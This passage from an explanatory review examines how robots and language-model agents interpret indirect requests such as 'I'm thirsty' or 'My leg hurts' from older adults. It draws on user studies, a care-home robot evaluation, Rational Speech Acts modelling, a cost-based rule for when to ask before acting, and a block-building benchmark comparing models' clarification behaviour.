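After each task, participants rated how smoothly the team had worked, how far they and the robot shared a goal, how much they trusted its performance, and how human-like it seemed. The robot that understood indirect requests scored higher on all four. The statistical model's estimates were 0.96 for smoothness, 1.11 for trust, 2.31 for shared goals and 2.71 for human-likeness. If these are log-odds, as is usual for this type of model, the odds of a higher rating were about 2.6, 3, 10 and 15 times as great for that robot. The estimates are imprecise. For trust, the 95% confidence interval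 runs from 0.14 to 2.07, so the effect could be anywhere from very slight to large.

These all measure how people felt about the work. Zhang and colleagues did not report whether the teams with the more capable robot finished faster or made fewer mistakes. The robot also never misinterpreted a request in the condition where it understood indirect speech, because a human interpreted the requests. A robot working without human help would sometimes guess wrong. Some participants thought errors would frustrate them more if the robot seemed more human, while others thought they would be more forgiving.

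In interviews, several participants said direct commands were clearer when a task needed precision, and two said commands were better for high-risk work. One participant who had used the literal robot considered it capable and reliable as long as some wording would get it to do the task. Another had the robot that understood indirect requests but mostly gave it commands, because his experience with language models had made him doubt that it would understand anything else.

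These are opinions, and the study did not test which kind of request works better when a mistake could hurt someone. People don't always speak plainly when the stakes are high. In Curl and Drew's study, some callers to out-of-hours doctors described serious symptoms very tentatively. A care robot can reasonably ask for clear confirmation before it lifts someone out of bed, but it shouldn't assume that anything important will be phrased as a command.

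When the literal robot didn't do what users asked, they often thought it had misheard them, so they repeated the same indirect request slowly, word by word, and got the same result. Once they realised that it needed commands, they mostly used them, but they sometimes slipped back into indirect requests without noticing. One participant still preferred indirect requests even after learning that the robot couldn't handle them.

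### Do older people talk to robots this way?

Most of the people in these experiments were not older adults. Williams and colleagues included people up to age 69, but the average age was 34, and nobody in Zhang and colleagues' study was over 45.

Guibert (2013), in *Older adults don't speak 'robot,' study finds*, describes a study by the universities of Notre Dame and Missouri in which 64 older adults in a simulated home gave directions for finding an object, either to a robot or to a human-like avatar called Brian. They used fewer words with the robot. They also tended to describe locations to the robot from their own point of view, but to Brian from his. If a woman facing the robot says that her glasses are "on the left", the robot may have to look to its own right.

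This suggests that older people may be willing to adjust how they talk to a machine, but it doesn't show whether they would ask for the glasses directly. The experimenters told participants to send the robot to find something, so participants didn't have to decide whether to ask or how politely. Short requests aren't necessarily direct, either, since a hint like "I'm thirsty" is shorter than most commands. According to Laura Carlson, one of the study's leaders, older adults say they want to speak naturally to robots that fetch things, and she wants the robots to adapt to them.

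In *Do we mitigate face-threatening acts even when communicating with faceless robotic arms?*, Coelho, Sanchez-Stockhammer and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the form of requests. They asked native German speakers to assemble an IKEA shelf, seven with a robot arm that experimenters secretly controlled and the others with a human partner. The researchers then classified everything participants said to get their partner to do something or answer a question.

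| Form of utterance | To the robot (327) | To a person (72) |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and similar forms, such as "Let go" | 205 (63%) | 15 (21%) |
| Conventional indirect requests, such as "Can you give it to me?" | 50 (15%) | 5 (7%) |
| Less conventional forms, such as "I would say each of us does one side" | 5 (2%) | 12 (17%) |
| Questions that need a spoken answer, such as "Is everything okay?" | 67 (20%) | 40 (56%) |

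Participants gave the robot far more commands than they gave a person. They used the German infinitive, a form common on signs such as "Do not disturb", 47 times with the robot and never with a person. Conventional indirect requests also made up a larger share of what they said to the robot, mostly because people working together asked each other so many questions. Without those questions, the share was 19% with the robot and 16% with a person. The bigger difference was in the less conventional forms, which participants hardly used with the robot.

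Participants also softened what they said to the robot less often than what they said to a person. Coelho and colleagues counted 24 softening words or forms of any kind in the 327 utterances to the robot (about 7 per hundred) and 14 in the 72 utterances to a person (about 19 per hundred). Participants did say "please" only to the robot, seven times, each time with a command.

The study had only 13 participants, so one or two talkative people could have shaped the results. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists, so the study provides little evidence about older adults. The robot also contributed little to the conversation, and guiding a mechanical arm into place may require many short commands no matter who is doing it.

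How people phrase requests to a robot may also depend on whether they think a human is controlling it. In *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, Bennett, Williams and colleagues had 33 people aged 18 to 25 explain a task to a person and to a robot. Among those who believed the robot was autonomous, 29% made at least one indirect request to it, while 71% made one to the person. Among those who believed a human was controlling it, 56% made one to the robot and 50% to the person. This difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the overall proportion of indirect instructions did not differ. Still, it fits the idea that people soften their requests more when they think they are addressing a person.

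### Should people learn to give plain commands?

If people already speak more directly to machines, teaching them to use commands might be simplest. The person who finally got water from the robot waiter found a wording that worked and kept using it. Several of Zhang and colleagues' participants thought having to use commands would stop being a problem once they were used to it. *How Not to Order Water from a Robot Waiter*, an IEEE Spectrum article on the waiter experiment, suggests that a little instruction beforehand would probably have avoided the trouble altogether.

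The phrase that wakes the robot might help too. Coelho and colleagues describe an experiment with 30 students in which the experimenter woke the robot with either "Hey, Pepper" or "Excuse me, Pepper". The results suggested that the politer phrase could lead people to make more indirect requests. If so, a short, plain wake phrase might encourage users to make requests more directly.

A robot that acts only on commands is also easier to predict and correct. If a man remarks that it's getting dark, it won't draw the curtains. If it does something he doesn't want, he can usually work out which command caused it and change what he says next time. With a robot that infers what he wants, he may not know which remark set it off, and he might start watching what he says at home.

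However, the user of such a robot has to remember the rule when asking, recognise that the wording caused the failure, and find a command that will work. Zhang and colleagues' participants, most of them young adults, had trouble with the first two. A person with memory loss may not remember yesterday's lesson, and so may face misunderstandings like the robot waiter's every morning. None of these experiments tested this with people who have memory loss, but Qiu and colleagues noted that even having to say a robot's name can be an extra effort for people with dementia. Zhang and colleagues argue that older people shouldn't have to adapt to robots. Giving commands may also be uncomfortable for people who already hesitate to ask human helpers for things, as many home-care users do.

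A robot can be predictable without being this literal. If it always treats "Can you bring me my glasses?" as a request to bring them, the user can rely on that as much as on a command. Fixed rules are enough for this, and robots that run on language models don't need programmers to write a rule for each phrase. The robot will sometimes fetch the glasses when the user only wanted to know whether it could, but that mistake is easy to correct. In Coelho and colleagues' study, 50 of the 55 indirect requests to the robot used conventional forms, so accepting those forms would remove most of the need for training, at least for speakers like those in the study.

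Hints are harder for the robot to handle. When the woman in the armchair remarks on her tea, it could reply, "If you'd like the tea, just say 'bring the tea'." She would not have to remember the command, although she would have to ask openly for help. But the robot could only offer this if it already suspected that she wanted the tea, and a strictly literal robot would have no reason to suspect that.

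## A care-home robot that acts on "I'm thirsty" and "My leg hurts"

In *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities*, Liu, Vu and Liu (2026) describe a robot that goes to fetch a drink when someone says "I'm thirsty" and calls a nurse when someone says "My leg hurts". The researchers, at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, designed it for care homes, where they expect residents to express many of their needs indirectly. The robot is a low wheeled base with a microphone, a loudspeaker and a camera that turns to keep the person in view. They don't list an arm, so presumably someone else has to load the drink. They have tested the robot only in a simulated care facility and plan to try it in a real one.

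### Five actions or a question

The robot handles an utterance in four steps:

1. The person's speech goes to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI that takes in audio and replies aloud.
2. The model also receives the robot's current mode and a map of seven named places, including the bathroom, the nurse station and the medication room.
3. Written instructions tell the model to choose one of five actions: follow the user, go to a place on the map, alert staff, fetch an item, or stop. If the request is unclear or impossible, it should ask a question instead.
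4. Software checks the choice before the robot moves. It blocks any destination that isn't on the map and any action that doesn't fit the situation, such as driving off during an emergency, and the robot then asks the user a question.

The robot's choice depends on the utterance, the mode, the map and the instructions. The system also tracks the conversation, but the model has no information about whether the woman who says she is thirsty has a full glass beside her, or whether a nurse looked at her leg an hour ago, unless someone has mentioned it.

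A separate vision model checks the camera images for falls and abnormal postures. If it detects one, the robot stops what it is doing, alerts staff and asks the person how they are. This is sensible because someone who has just fallen may not be able to call for help. However, the vision model passes on only a fall signal, so the language model can't use the camera images to interpret "My leg hurts". Liu and colleagues illustrate the fall response with one example scenario and give no figures for missed falls or false alarms.

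The fixed list of actions is a safeguard. If the model misinterprets a remark about lunch, the robot may make a pointless trip or call a nurse unnecessarily, but it can't invent a new way of moving near a frail person. The list doesn't ensure that the model picks the right action, though, or fully restrict what the robot can do. The software checks places against the map, but the instructions don't specify which items the robot may fetch. In one test conversation, the user says "I feel dizzy" and then asks for their heart medicine. The robot passed if it alerted staff and then fetched the medicine from the medication room. The request is clear, but some heart medicines can cause dizziness, and the researchers mention no check by a nurse before the robot delivers them. A rule that only staff hand out medicines would fix this without improving the robot's understanding.

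The list may also push the model towards acting, because none of the five actions is simply to reply. The robot can talk, so it could presumably sympathise with someone whose leg hurts, but its instructions are to choose an action that matches what the user wants or ask a question.

Sometimes acting on a remark is clearly a good idea. When a user said "I can't see you when you are behind me", the robot moved up to travel alongside them. If the user had only been commenting, they could easily have sent it back.

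### Where the extra successes came from

Liu and colleagues tested their language model system against one that matched keywords to actions, giving each system nine instructions ten times each. A trial succeeded if the system chose the right action and the robot carried it out. The language model system succeeded in 84 of 90 trials and the keyword system in 44.

| What the user said | Action that counted as correct | Keywords (of 10) | Language model (of 10) |
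|---|---|---|---|
| "Take me to the restroom." | Guide to the bathroom | 10 | 10 |
| "Take me to exercise." | Guide to the rehabilitation room | 10 | 9 |
| "Can you stay with me for a while?" | Accompany the user | 10 | 10 |
| "I feel dizzy." | Alert a nurse | 0 | 9 |
| "I'm thirsty." | Fetch a drink | 0 | 9 |
| "My leg hurts." | Alert a nurse | 0 | 10 |
| "Take me to the restroom", then "Actually, go to the nurse station instead." | Change destination | 8 | 9 |
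| "I feel dizzy", then "And please fetch my heart medicine." | Alert a nurse, then fetch | 0 | 8 |
| "Take me to exercise", then "Wait, I'm too tired. Just stop here." | Stop | 6 | 10 |

The researchers classed "Can you stay with me for a while?" as an explicit command, although it is a conventional indirect request. The keyword system handled it every time, as the fixed rules of Briggs and colleagues did with such forms.

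The language model's advantage of 40 trials came mostly from hints. The three hints on their own accounted for 28 of these trials, and the conversation that opens with "I feel dizzy" accounted for another 8. The two conversations in which the user changes their mind added only 5, and the language model did worse by one trial on "Take me to exercise".

The keyword system's zeros are less informative than they look, because it presumably had no entries for "dizzy", "thirsty" or "hurts". A programmer who added them could have raised its score on the hints from 0 to 30 out of 30. The language model's advantage is that nobody has to think of the words in advance. It would probably understand "I'm parched" too, but the researchers didn't vary the wording. They repeated three sentences ten times each, which shows that the robot responds consistently to those sentences but gives little evidence of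 how many other hints it would understand.

Older people's own requests seem harder. For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people in China aged 59 to 84 and collected 249 tasks they wanted an AI agent to do on their phones. About 19% of the requests were indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it", and another 38% left out information the agent needed. The researchers then rewrote 100 of the requests as short, plain instructions. One agent's successes rose from 37 to 61, and another's from 23 to 46. On the 19 indirect requests in this sample, the first agent's successes rose from 6 to 12 and the second's from 5 to 9.

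Rewriting improved scores even for requests that were already clear, so hinting was only part of the problem. The scores also aren't directly comparable with the robot's 28 out of 30, because operating a phone app takes more steps than choosing one of five actions. But in some of the failures, an agent clearly took an indirect request too literally, treating it as a question about facts.

### What "My leg hurts" could have meant

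The robot called a nurse all ten times a user said "My leg hurts", and only that response counted as correct. The test couldn't show whether the robot would infer a request where none was intended, because it included no speaker who was just complaining.

Someone in a care home might say "My leg hurts" for many reasons:

- She wants a nurse to look at it.
- She wants a cushion under it.
- She wants the robot to slow down.
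- She is explaining why she would rather not go to exercise today.
- She is answering a question about how she is.
- She wants some sympathy, and perhaps a chat.

Many residents have thought about whether to call a nurse and decided against it. *Pain and Pain Management in Austrian Nursing Home Residents' Daily Lives* (Pichler, Eglseer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 28 residents of one nursing home, with a median age of 85.5, who had all been in pain during the previous week. They said they asked staff for help with pain only when they considered it absolutely necessary. They thought staff were short of time, especially at night, and usually offered only medication. One resident said she called nobody, because staff couldn't do anything anyway and she disliked swallowing pills. Some residents also hid their pain from their children to avoid burdening them. If a robot calls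 a nurse whenever such a resident mentions her leg, it overrides her decision, and she may stop mentioning it to the robot.

The same interviews also give a reason to call the nurse. Residents who keep quiet about pain may miss out on helpful treatment. Pichler and colleagues cite the Austrian Pain Society's view that underreporting of pain among older adults is a major problem, partly because many of them accept pain as an inevitable part of ageing. A robot that passed on a casual remark might get help for someone who would never have asked. Whether it should depends on details missing from the remark, such as whether the pain is new, how bad it is and whether the staff already know about it.

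Qiu and colleagues describe a voice assistant that collects older adults' reports of symptoms and summarizes them for clinicians to read later. As a middle course, a care robot could offer to add the painful leg to such a summary, and call a nurse at once only for sudden or severe pain. This might suit people who like to keep control of what a robot does for them. Qiu and colleagues also describe a study of drawing with a robot, in which older adults preferred to evaluate and approve its suggestions rather than leave the decisions to it.

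A robot can also miss pain that a resident doesn't mention. *Pain Management in People With Dementia Living in Nursing Homes* describes a resident who was calling for her mum. A nurse went into her room and asked whether she was in pain, and the resident said she had a headache. A robot that listened only for words like "hurts" would have missed the headache, and one that took her literally might have tried to find her mother.

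The other two hints carry different risks. Someone who says "I'm thirsty" usually wants a drink, and an unwanted glass of water does little harm unless a doctor has restricted the resident's fluids or she can swallow only thickened drinks. Alerting staff seems right when someone says "I feel dizzy", even as a passing remark, because an unnecessary visit is much less serious than a fall. So treating every hint as a request works well for dizziness, fairly well for thirst and less well for a sore leg, though the robot scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on all three.

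Some of the robot's six failures may have been reasonable responses. Liu and colleagues attribute them to ambiguous phrasing, which led the model to choose actions that were plausible but didn't match the protocol. The robot's instructions also tell it to ask when a request is unclear, but asking was never the correct response in the nine test cases, so the results don't show whether it can choose sensibly between acting and asking.

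### A test that could catch over-inferential errors

A fairer test would use the same words in situations where they are a request and in situations where they are not. *MUC (Memory, Unification, Control) and beyond* describes a brain study that used this design. People saw a picture along with the sentence "It is hot here", which is likely to be a request to open the door if the picture shows a door, but is just a statement if the picture shows a desert.

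A version for care robots might include pairs like these:

| Words | Scene where the robot should act | Scene where it should not |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm thirsty" | A woman sits alone beside an empty glass | A care assistant is already handing her a cup |
| "My leg hurts" | A man who has just knocked his leg can't stand on it | A nurse has just treated his leg, and he is telling a visitor about it |
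| "I feel dizzy" | A woman in the corridor is gripping the handrail | A character in a television drama says it |

A simple rule that "hurts" means "call a nurse" would have scored 10 out of 10 in the original test, but here it would fail in every scene where the man doesn't need a nurse. The robot might do no better. Unless the tone of voice or the earlier conversation differed, its language model would receive the same information in both scenes of a pair and have no basis for responding differently.

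*Theory of Mind and the brain substrates*, a review of research on how the brain processes such remarks, points out a weakness in the picture experiment. The indirect requests differed from the statements in two ways, since they were requests and they were indirect, so the researchers could not easily tell which difference had caused the brain activity. A robot test has a similar problem, because a robot that doesn't bring a drink may have missed the hint or may be unable to fetch things. Adding a direct request to the first scene, such as "Please bring me some water", would show which explanation is right.

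*Omni Demand Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on non-requests on a large scale, although not in robots. Of its 2,078 recorded or computer-generated scenes, 447 contain something that resembles a request but isn't one for the assistant. The speaker may be talking to someone else, joking, reading aloud or changing their mind, or the voice may come from a television. In the scenes with sound only, 11 of the 14 models responded to more than half of these false requests. GPT-Realtime-2, which is newer than the care-home robot's speech model and made by the same company, responded to 63.4%. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, responded to 16%.

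Seed 2.0 Lite was the best model at working out what users wanted when they made a genuine request, but it also responded to 80.7% of the false requests. A test containing only genuine requests would have ranked it first. The models also had trouble with hints, scoring about 7 to 8 percentage points lower on indirect or descriptive requests than on requests overall.

Chen and colleagues made these scenes difficult on purpose. They rejected scripts in which the words alone made it obvious that there was no request, so the models would probably make fewer mistakes in ordinary conversation. They also treat wanting emotional support as a kind of request, which is reasonable for a chatbot. A care robot needs separate scenes for this, in which a man tells it that his leg hurts and wants only a kind word. The robot would be wrong to ignore him or to call a nurse.

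Researchers running such a test also have to know what each speaker wanted. They can tell actors what to want before a scene begins, and they can ask residents afterwards, ideally in private. They should then report missed requests and unwanted actions separately, along with how often the robot asked a question, since a robot could avoid nearly every error by asking all the time.

Even a balanced test wouldn't show how often a robot would go wrong in daily use, because that depends on how often people hint that they want something and how often they just talk. Suppose each of 40 residents mentions an ache twice a day and wants a nurse one time in eight. A robot that called a nurse every time would make 80 calls a day, 70 of them unwanted. The nurses would probably start to ignore its calls, which would be dangerous when a resident did want help.

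### Older users and the failures that studies report

Liu and colleagues also asked ten people to compare their robot with a keyword-based version and one that followed the user without talking. The participants rated the language model version highest on all five measures, including how accurately it understood them and how little mental effort it took. But they were all aged 20 to 30, so their ratings are weak evidence of how an 85-year-old with poor hearing would find the robot, or whether she would mind a nurse coming because she had said her leg hurt.

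Researchers often take the shortcut of testing care robots on people other than the intended users. Qiu and colleagues found that feeding robots had been tested on adults without disabilities, and physical-care guidance on young adults. Some researchers had designed systems for people with dementia but tested them on simulated patients, or left people with dementia out.

The robot is less typical in using its language model to choose actions. Most of the care robots that Qiu and colleagues reviewed use theirs only for talking, so if one misreads a hint, it will usually just say the wrong thing. The reviewers expect care robots in the near future to have a limited set of skills and to defer when unsure, which is roughly what the five actions and the option to ask are meant to achieve.

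*Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more realistic trials, in which 97 people at a geriatric day hospital in Paris talked to ARI, a wheeled humanoid robot that answers questions about the hospital. About two thirds were patients, with an average age of 79, and the rest were relatives or friends. The trial had three rounds, with different people in each, and the team added a language model after the first. Average acceptability scores rose from 15.4 out of 30 to 20.9 and then 22.5. Usability rose from 47.9 out of 100 to 57.4 and then 69.3. Both final scores were below the thresholds for a marketable product, which are 25.81 for acceptability and 72 for usability.

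The language model probably helped, but it wasn't the only reason usability improved. The rise in usability between the first two rounds was not statistically significant. The significant rise came in the third round, when the robot already had a language model and the team had refined its instructions and improved its speech recognition. ARI still sometimes misinterpreted vague remarks or gave generic answers to them. One relative in the last round said they had to force themselves to phrase questions unnaturally, much like the people who had to give commands to the literal robot waiter.

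In *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025) analysed video of 28 older patients talking to ARI before and after the change. The share of exchanges in which the robot gave a relevant, coherent answer rose from 25% to 74.5%. Failures to understand fell from 47.2% of exchanges to 17%, and inappropriate replies from 36.1% to 14.9%. But the updated robot broke off mid-answer in 14.9% of exchanges, which the earlier version never did. Only ten patients used the earlier version, and the team improved other parts of the system at the same time. Some patients blamed themselves when the robot didn't understand, wondering if they were speaking too quietly or if their mask was the problem.

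Such detailed counts are unusual. Qiu and colleagues found that few studies report how often a robot failed, nearly failed or called in a person, or when a caregiver should step in. They single out one study for its openness. It reported that 47% of the user inputs the robot logged led to a fallback response because the system's confidence in its interpretation was too low.

Blavette and colleagues' categories cover failures to understand, inappropriate or unfinished replies, and technical faults. These are enough for a robot that only talks, but one that fetches things and calls nurses also needs a record of the times it did something the resident didn't want. A nurse who answered a call could ask the resident whether she had wanted someone to come, but a resident who worries about being a burden might apologise or say she was glad of the visit either way.

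## When to infer and when to ask: a block-building test with two speakers

The care-home robot had instructions to ask when a request was unclear, but they didn't specify how unclear it had to be. To set that threshold, a designer needs to know how likely each reading of a remark is and whether asking is worth the trouble, both of which depend on who is speaking.

### How a remark changes the odds

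Some people hint whenever they want something. Others ask outright, and when they mention the cold they are only talking about the cold. The Rational Speech Acts model offers a way to take this into account. In 2016, Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, described it as Grice's reasoning put into probabilities, with a listener who works back from the words to what a helpful speaker would have meant. The speaker in turn has a simpler listener in mind, one who takes every word literally. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, write the model in this order:

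1. **Literal listener:** L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) × P(w). Here u is the utterance and w is a situation the speaker might be in. P(w) is the prior, which is how likely that situation was before she spoke. ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if the words are true in that situation and 0 if they are false. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the listener scales the results to add up to 1.
2. **Usefulness:** U(u, w) = log L₀(w | u) − C(u). An utterance is more useful the more strongly it points the literal listener to the right situation. C(u) is the cost of saying it, such as the effort.
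3. **Speaker:** S(u | w) ∝ exp(α × U(u, w)). The speaker chooses more useful utterances more often. If α is 0 she chooses at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably she picks the best one.
4. **Listener:** L(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) × P(w). The listener weighs how likely each situation was against how likely she would have been to say this in it.

Goodman and Frank illustrate this with three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses, and one with neither. A speaker can say either "My friend has glasses" or "My friend has a hat", and she mentions the glasses. A literal listener could not tell which of the two faces with glasses she meant. But if her friend wore both, mentioning the hat would have identified the face, since only one has a hat. If all three faces are equally likely at first, the model ignores the effort of saying each sentence, and α is 1, this reasoning raises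 the probability that she means the face with only glasses from 1/2 to 3/4.

Scontras and colleagues point out that prior knowledge can outweigh this reasoning. If the listener already thought the friend with the hat was more than three times as likely to be meant as the one with only glasses, the friend with the hat would still be the better guess.

In experiments with similar games, people divided 100 dollars among the possible answers, and the model closely matched their average bets. But these games offer only a few words and pictures. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) explain that researchers usually write out by hand what the speaker could have said or meant. Nobody can do that for every remark in a living room. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that language models were good at suggesting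 alternatives, but less good at the more technical judgements about them that the theory needs.

In an invented example, an older woman tells her care robot, "It's a bit chilly in here." Before she spoke, the robot had estimated a 0.4 chance that she wanted the heating turned up, based on the thermometer and the time of day. Her words are true whether or not she wants that, so a literal listener would stay at 0.4.

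Suppose she is deferential. She hints like this on 60% of the occasions when she wants the heating up, and makes the same remark idly on 10% of the others. The probability that she is making a request is then:

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8

A blunt woman who wants the heating up usually says so, and hints on only 10% of those occasions. If she makes idle remarks about the cold as often as the deferential woman does, the probability that she wants the heating up when she mentions the cold is 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4, the same as before she spoke. The remark doesn't help the robot decide, because she is just as likely to make it when she wants nothing.

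The prior matters too. On a mild evening, when the chance that anyone wanted more heat was 0.1, the deferential woman's remark would raise it only to 0.4. The words "a bit" need not lower any of these figures, because many older people soften requests they fully mean.

The cost term can account for the difference between the two women. Suppose each can only hint or ask outright, and α is 1. The deferential woman will hint 60% of the time if her cost for asking outright is about 1.3 units higher than for hinting, and the blunt woman will hint 10% of the time if her cost for hinting is about 1.3 units higher than for asking. The cost here is mostly social, such as the discomfort of imposing on someone.

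People seem to keep track of such differences. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues had 96 people play a game in which a partner sent a shape or a colour to pick out one of three images. One partner chose messages as a helpful speaker would, and the other chose at random among true messages. When a message was ambiguous, reasoning about what else the partner could have sent always led to the right image with the helpful partner, but only about two thirds of the time with the random one.

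With either partner, the participants mostly chose the image that this reasoning favoured, which was still the better choice. But their confidence in it grew with the helpful partner and fell with the random one, while their confidence about unambiguous messages did not change. Naszádi and colleagues suggest that in ordinary conversation, low confidence could lead a listener to ask for clarification.

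### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the robot's best reading of a remark has probability p of being right. If the robot acts on it, it gains g when the reading is right and loses l when it is wrong. A question costs c, and its answer settles the matter, so that the robot then gets the gain for certain. The two choices are worth:

- act at once: p × g − (1 − p) × l
- ask first: g − c

Acting is better when the first amount is larger than the second. Subtracting g from both gives −(1 − p) × (g + l) > −c, so the robot should act without asking when:

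p > 1 − c/(g + l)

A mistake makes the outcome worse by g + l, because the robot misses the gain (g) and does harm (l). The robot should ask when that difference, multiplied by the chance of a mistake, is greater than the trouble of asking.

The table applies this to a blanket and a dose of medicine, using invented values. The person in the second and fourth rows finds questions tiring or confusing, so each question carries twice the penalty.

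| Situation | Gain (g) | Loss (l) | Cost of asking (c) | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Blanket, questions are tiring | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Medicine | 10 | 90 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Medicine, questions are tiring | 10 | 90 | 2 | 0.98 |

If the deferential woman's remark makes it 0.8 likely that she wants a blanket, the robot should bring one, but it should not hand over medicine on the same evidence. If questions tire her, the threshold for the blanket falls to 0.5. With only two possible readings, one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the robot should never ask about the blanket. Her tiredness hardly affects the decision about medicine.

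Another drawback of asking is the embarrassment of having to accept or refuse openly. The robot could reduce that embarrassment by silently putting the blanket within her reach.

Williams, Briggs and colleagues designed a search-and-rescue robot that asked for clarification whenever its evidence was scarce or evenly balanced. Its threshold for asking did not depend on how serious a mistake would be, so it would have treated the blanket and the medicine the same way.

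The formula is simple partly because it assumes that over-literal and over-inferential errors are equally harmful, which they often aren't. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a man who mentions feeling dizzy needs a nurse. If a needless call is a loss of 1 and a missed need is a loss of 20, the expected loss is 0.7 for calling and 6 for not calling. If the robot can't ask, it should call, even though he probably doesn't need a nurse. The robot has to compare the expected results of its actions, because acting on the most likely reading isn't always best.

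Answers can also be wrong, because a person may mishear the question, lose track of it, or say yes to be agreeable. If the answer is right with probability r, asking is worth r × g − (1 − r) × l − c, and the threshold for acting falls to r − c/(g + l). For the blanket, an r of 0.9 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.65. Once the robot's own reading is more likely to be right than the answer, asking is pointless, because the original reading would remain more likely even if the answer contradicted it.

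For the medicine, the threshold falls to 0.89, but passing it does not justify handing over the pills. With p at 0.9, acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, which is better than asking this person only because asking is worth −1. The robot should leave the medicine where it is and ask a nurse, whose answer is more reliable.

### Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) built a test in which this threshold has a known value. In the test, called *Build What I Mean*, a language model follows written instructions to place coloured blocks on a grid. An instruction might call for a row of three yellow blocks and then two more on top of the leftmost one, without giving the colour of those two. The natural inference is that they should be yellow too. Similarly, if an instruction leaves out the height of a stack, the model would naturally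 infer the same height as the last stack.

Two speakers each give the builder 20 instructions, of which 8 are complete and 12 leave something out. Pragmatic Pia leaves out only what the builder can infer from context. When Literal Lisa leaves something out, inferring it from context gives the structure she had in mind only a third of the time, though what she does say is always right. After each instruction, the builder learns what the speaker wanted.

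A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The builder may ask one question per instruction, which takes away 5 points and always gets a true answer. The builder should therefore ask when the probability that its reading is right is below 1 − 5/(10 + 10) = 0.75. With Pia, the reading from context is always right, so a builder who knows her should never ask. With Lisa, that reading is right with a probability of about 0.33, so the builder should ask whenever her instruction has a gap.

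No builder knows this at the start, but it can find out quickly. Suppose a builder begins as confident in context as if it had already seen nine successes and one failure. Three failures in a row would lower its estimate to 9/13, or about 0.69, and it should then start asking. It could keep learning after that, because each answer also shows whether the context would have led it to the right structure.

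Bila and colleagues tested three models from 2025 in four sessions each. The table compares the models' results with those of three strategies carried out without building mistakes. The points are calculated from the payoffs, the accuracies and the numbers of questions.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
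| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Always follow the context | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Ask at every gap | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Ask only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

None of the models treated the two speakers very differently. GPT-5.1 almost never asked. Gemini asked at nearly every gap, even though Pia's gaps always had an obvious filling. Claude asked Lisa one more question than Pia on average, too small a difference to mean much over four sessions.

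Gemini was much more accurate than GPT-5.1 but earned fewer points because it lost about 119 for asking questions. All three models earned less than a builder who never asked and trusted the context even with Lisa. Some of this shortfall came from ordinary building errors or odd guesses. Gemini got a true answer about almost every gap and still built about one structure in seven incorrectly, so even in this test it is too generous to assume that asking a question settles the matter.

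The models' reported certainty did differ between the speakers. In a separate experiment, Bila and colleagues did not let the models ask questions and had them rate their certainty from 1 to 4 after each structure. When instructions had gaps, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's was about 0.3 lower and Claude's was 0.1 lower. When instructions were complete, ratings were high for both speakers. Although GPT-5.1 had the largest drop, it never asked Lisa a question in the version that allowed questions.

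When the models were asked to compare the speakers afterwards, they usually identified Lisa as the one who left out more, although she and Pia left out the same amount. A robot that made this mistake about its owner might ask her for fuller instructions instead of learning which missing details it can infer.

People did distinguish between the speakers. In an earlier study with the same instructions, 40 participants asked questions about 37.1% of the literal speaker's instructions and 27.5% of the other speaker's, or about 7.4 and 5.5 questions per 20 instructions. The comparison with the models is loose, because the participants got no answers and lost no points. These 40 were also only half the sample, and the other half never asked anything. Those who did ask also questioned the reliable speaker, which was unnecessary. But typing a question that will get no reply takes some effort and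 gains nothing, so the higher rate for the literal speaker suggests that participants noticed that this speaker was less reliable.

In a pilot with no penalty for questions, the models asked at almost every gap. This is correct by the formula, since the threshold rises to 1 when the penalty c is 0. But a robot that has no instructions about the penalty may ask far too many questions. In a home, nobody would state a penalty such as 5 points per question. The robot would have to estimate it from cues such as a sigh or a short answer, and it would change with the time of day.

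Stronger models have come out since, so the scores in the table don't show what the best models can do now. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, tested slightly later models, including GPT-5.4-mini, in a harder building game. Three directors each see one side of the target, and a builder can act or ask for clarification. When a single GPT-5.4-mini builder could see everything, it finished 93% of the structure on average. When directors had to put the instructions into words, this fell to 46%, even though every player could still see all the views. The drop came from communication, since the builder could manage the blocks. However, GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and that game has more ways to go wrong than a missing colour.

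Training can make models better at inferring what a speaker means. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare what a speaker said with what she would probably have said if she had meant something else. One fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, scored within a percentage point of people on three tests of implied meaning. But those tests include no speaker like Lisa. A model that is excellent at making the natural inference would make it for her too, and would be wrong two times out of three.

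### Asking when more than one option is left

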